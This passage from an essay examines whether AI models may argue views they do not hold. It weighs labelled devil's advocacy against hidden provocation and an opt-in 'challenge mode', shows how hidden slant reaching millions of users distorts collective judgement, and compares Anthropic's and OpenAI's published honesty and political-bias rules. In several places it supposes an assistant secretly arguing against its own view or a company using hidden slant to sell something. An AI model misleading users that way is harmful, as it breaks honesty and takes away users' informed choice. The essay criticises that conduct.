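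A smaller effect isn't necessarily worse either. In the earlier example, a user who mistook the AI's role for a forecast dropped to 20%. A label would prevent that drop and leave the user better off. Hidden provocation may still produce more thought in some cases, but experimenters would have to show that the thought improves judgement and doesn't just reflect misplaced trust in the AI's opinion.

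Users could consent in advance to hearing arguments the AI does not believe. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the example of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often betray each other. Players can say false things because everyone has agreed to that. Similarly, a user could turn on a "challenge mode" in which the assistant sometimes argues against its own view without saying when.

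This largely answers the objection about consent, but it makes the assistant less informative. Suppose its yes-or-no forecasts are right 80% of the time, and in challenge mode it reverses one in five of them at random. The share of its statements that are right falls to:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The user can't tell which statements the AI has reversed, so they can trust even the sincere ones only 68% of the time. If it reversed half, its forecasts would be no more accurate than a coin toss. Challenge mode might therefore suit someone rehearsing for a board meeting, but not someone about to act on the answer.

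Secrecy also takes a choice away from the user. A user who knows that the assistant is playing a role can argue back, ask for its real estimate or tell it to stop. Without that knowledge, the user has to rely on the designer's good intentions, and a company could use the same technique to sell something.

### One assistant, many users

A teacher who argues one side influences a single class, and the teacher next door may argue the other. An AI assistant can give the same slanted argument to millions of people. Even a small effect on each of them could noticeably shift public opinion, and if they had all heard the same argument, they would not discover the slant by talking to each other.

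Barnett's point about independent votes helps explain the danger. Suppose five people are each right 75% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. The majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all five copy an assistant that is right 80% of the time, each becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. A widely used adviser can therefore improve individual judgements and still make collective ones worse.

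The same problem arises with sincere opinions, so a label doesn't fully solve it. A company could reduce it by having the assistant argue a randomly chosen side to each user. Users' errors might roughly cancel out across the population, but each person would still hear only one side. Presenting both cases to everyone would avoid a common slant without that drawback.

### What do developers' rules say?

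Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave, and both allow advocacy that a user has asked for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic also uses in training, describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from its model, Claude. The essay *Model Integrity and Character* quotes the constitution's honesty standards, which include that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true" and tries to have calibrated uncertainty.

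The word "sincerely" exempts role-play. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic counts playing devil's advocate as a "performative assertion" when the model does it explicitly. Anthropic's standards therefore allow labelled advocacy but not unlabelled advocacy or overstatement. The constitution also rules out white lies, so a designer couldn't excuse a hidden provocation by saying it was for the user's own good.

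OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework for model behaviour. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025) lists the rules of an early 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't be sycophantic", "Do not lie" and a rule about presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The rule against sycophancy calls for a firm sounding board instead of constant praise. It requires honest criticism but does not require opposing users whatever they say.

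OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats many of these rules as defaults that users or developers can override. That makes sense when users ask for a one-sided argument themselves. It is less reassuring when a developer turns off objectivity in an app, because the app's users may not know. Whether they have consented then depends on what the developer tells them.

OpenAI is stricter about politics. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from several political viewpoints. An AI grader checks each answer for five kinds of bias. These include expressing political opinions as the model's own, and covering only one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for a single side.

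An answer can therefore be honest and still count as biased. If an assistant sincerely thinks a country should admit more immigrants and says so, it misleads nobody about its view, but OpenAI would mark the answer down. OpenAI would also mark down an unrequested case for one side, even if it were clearly labelled. The test doesn't cover questions like the one about 1 March, where an assistant can give its own estimate without taking a political side.

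OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics, and even 0.01% of a billion responses is 100,000. The grader was also an OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, so it may have missed slants it shared with the models it was grading.

These rules make it hard for an assistant to argue a provocative political position without warning, but it can still offer to argue one. If a user makes a confident claim about immigration, the assistant could ask, "Would you like to hear the strongest case against that?" A user who says yes has asked for one side and knows why the assistant is arguing it.
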